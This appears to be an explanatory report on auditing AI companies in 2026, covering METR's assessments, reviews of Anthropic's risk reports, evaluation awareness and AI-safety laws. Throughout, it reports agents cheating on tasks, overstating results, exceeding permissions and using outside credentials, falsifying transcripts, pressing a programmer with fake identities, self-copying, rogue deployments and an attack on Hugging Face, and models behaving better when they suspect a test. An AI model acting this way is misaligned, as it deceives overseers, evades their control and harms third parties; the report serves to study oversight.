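In May 2026 METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, the first attempt to assess the risk from agents inside several AI companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information on how it used and monitored the models. METR assessed each company as a whole because the danger from an internal agent depends on both the model and the company's safeguards.

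The investigators first looked at what agents were able to do. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when agents could easily check their progress, they completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts.

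The evidence on motive came mainly from hard tasks, where METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular AI service, but the account had run out of credit, so it found a free model elsewhere. An agent that behaves like this might start extra copies of itself just to get more computing power. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

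The safeguards limiting agents' opportunities to cause harm varied in quality. The companies' monitors caught many harmful actions, but agents commonly had all the permissions of the employee who had started them. Anthropic and OpenAI protected model weights better by requiring two people to approve access, so an agent would have had more trouble copying its own weights than starting more instances of itself.

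METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them robust. A large deployment could not have stayed hidden from an active investigation, and even a small one would not have survived a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's finding covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. OpenAI's agents left their first known message for one another on 12 May, a week before METR published, and attacked Hugging Face in July. METR had warned that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months, and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Even an accurate annual or half-yearly audit can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

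### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic gave three main reasons for this rating. It thought its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it had missed, and it expected its safeguards to prevent most of the harm if it was wrong.

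Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the first support. They put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

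An assurance that depends on limited capability stops holding as models improve. If a later model became good at acting covertly, Anthropic could not reach the same rating in the same way, and would need much stronger evidence about the model's motives or Anthropic's safeguards. METR's assessment of the four companies has the same weakness, because the agents' rogue deployments stayed small for lack of means.

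The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company has since promised outside evaluators, so they could find gaps in the argument but not check the facts behind it.

### How independent the auditors are

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Both cases suggest that reviewers can disagree with the company. But readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed, so they cannot tell from them how often a company would use its veto.

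Audits are also limited by what the audited company allows to be published. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, and a competitor's progress might itself be dangerous, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

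In September Amodei promised embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

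Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which can impose penalties. METR can only publish, and sometimes needs permission to do that. But its criticisms of Anthropic count against the claim that its ties make it useless. METR also admits that it left some unflattering claims out of the *Frontier Risk Report* when they were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Its criticisms therefore deserve considerable weight, but the absence of a criticism does not imply approval.

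### Tests that the model recognises

Audits and company frameworks rely heavily on tests of how a model behaves. If a model suspects it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In pre-release testing by AISI, reported in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous tendency. A model with the tendency would misbehave in 90% of the tests it mistook for real work, and a model without it would always pass. If a dangerous model never recognises tests, passing one test lowers the company's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it fails only 3.6% of tests, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.7%.

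Running more tests may not solve the problem. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would give the company a 97% chance of catching the dangerous model at least once, but they are unlikely to be. The 4% that the model mistakes for real work may be the dullest ones, where it has no opportunity to do anything wrong.

A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it doesn't matter and carry on, so the 96% also isn't the share of tests in which the model behaved differently. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,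 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the related model Claude Fable 5.2 in one situation, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. Anthropic asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the change in Fable 5.2's behaviour also appears to be a failure of instructions.

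peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate of nearly zero in most of the environments of a larger benchmark. Elsewhere it seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Its good score may therefore have come largely from recognising obvious traps.

Anthropic's own results are open to the same doubt. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The newer model may really be more careful, but it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

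XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a disagreement about a similar improvement. After Mythos 5 used false identities to press a programmer into accepting malicious code, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each analysed why, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

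Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to learn that it suspects a test, but this may become less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving topics out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. If a model started doing it without being told, testers would see fewer mentions of tests and might conclude that the model suspected them less often. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

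Auditors can rely less on tests by examining records of real work. METR did this for the *Frontier Risk Report*, giving little weight to propensity tests or staged demonstrations and more to incidents companies had disclosed. This approach requires companies to keep good records and share them.

### What the laws require

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get round oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. 80,000 Hours claims that transparency laws in California, New York and the EU apply only once a company starts selling a model to the public, which is wrong for California.

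Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act discusses self-replication by name. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to assess risks including loss of control. The code also requires them to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and gives a model's removal of its own weights as an example of such a breach.

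| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |
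| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI, with revenue of about $10 billion a quarter, brings in that much in roughly 13 minutes. The law may still influence companies through publicity and employees who don't want to break it. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises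 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six companies that agreed to the White House deadlines. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place, so nobody can say what the auditors will check until those standards are set.

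Laws that require a framework mostly let the company decide what goes into it, so an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework will give a good report to one that promised little. Calvin also complains that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility.

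### Would the laws have covered the incidents of 2026?

SB 53 was in force throughout, but most of the incidents probably fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's victims caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage.

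The last category might have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people.

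If the law had clearly covered such behaviour, the deadline would have mattered. A 15-day deadline starting with OpenAI's alert about the message board on 27 June would have ended on 12 July, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 30 June, a week before the hacking tests resumed. But a deadline starts only when someone recognises an incident, and staff at the time let the test continue.

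The EU rules cover models that a company puts on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the rules probably did not apply to them. OpenAI reported the German wiki episode to the European Commission, but the public learned of it from Reuters.

A quick report can also give the wrong cause. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but the company later backed away from that explanation. Regulators would do better to require a short notice first and a fuller explanation once investigators have examined the transcripts.

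A report to California would not have warned the victims either, because it goes to the state's emergency services office. The Australian government learned about the intrusion into its statistics portal in September, nearly three months after it happened. An organisation that has to replace stolen credentials benefits more from prompt notice by the developer than from a confidential filing in another country.

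These laws place duties on developers, so they would not have applied to AISI as the organisation running a test, or to the security researcher whose agent copied customer records from WorkOS. Ordinary hacking and data protection laws apply to people who run agents, but they work mainly after the harm has happened and only if someone can identify the operator.

Small models that can copy themselves also fall outside SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across three rented servers in Palisade's experiment, has 27 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model of that size would reach the limit only after about 600 trillion tokens, many times what developers normally use. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B, and a person who wanted to release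 it as a worm would not comply with a requirement to file a safety framework.
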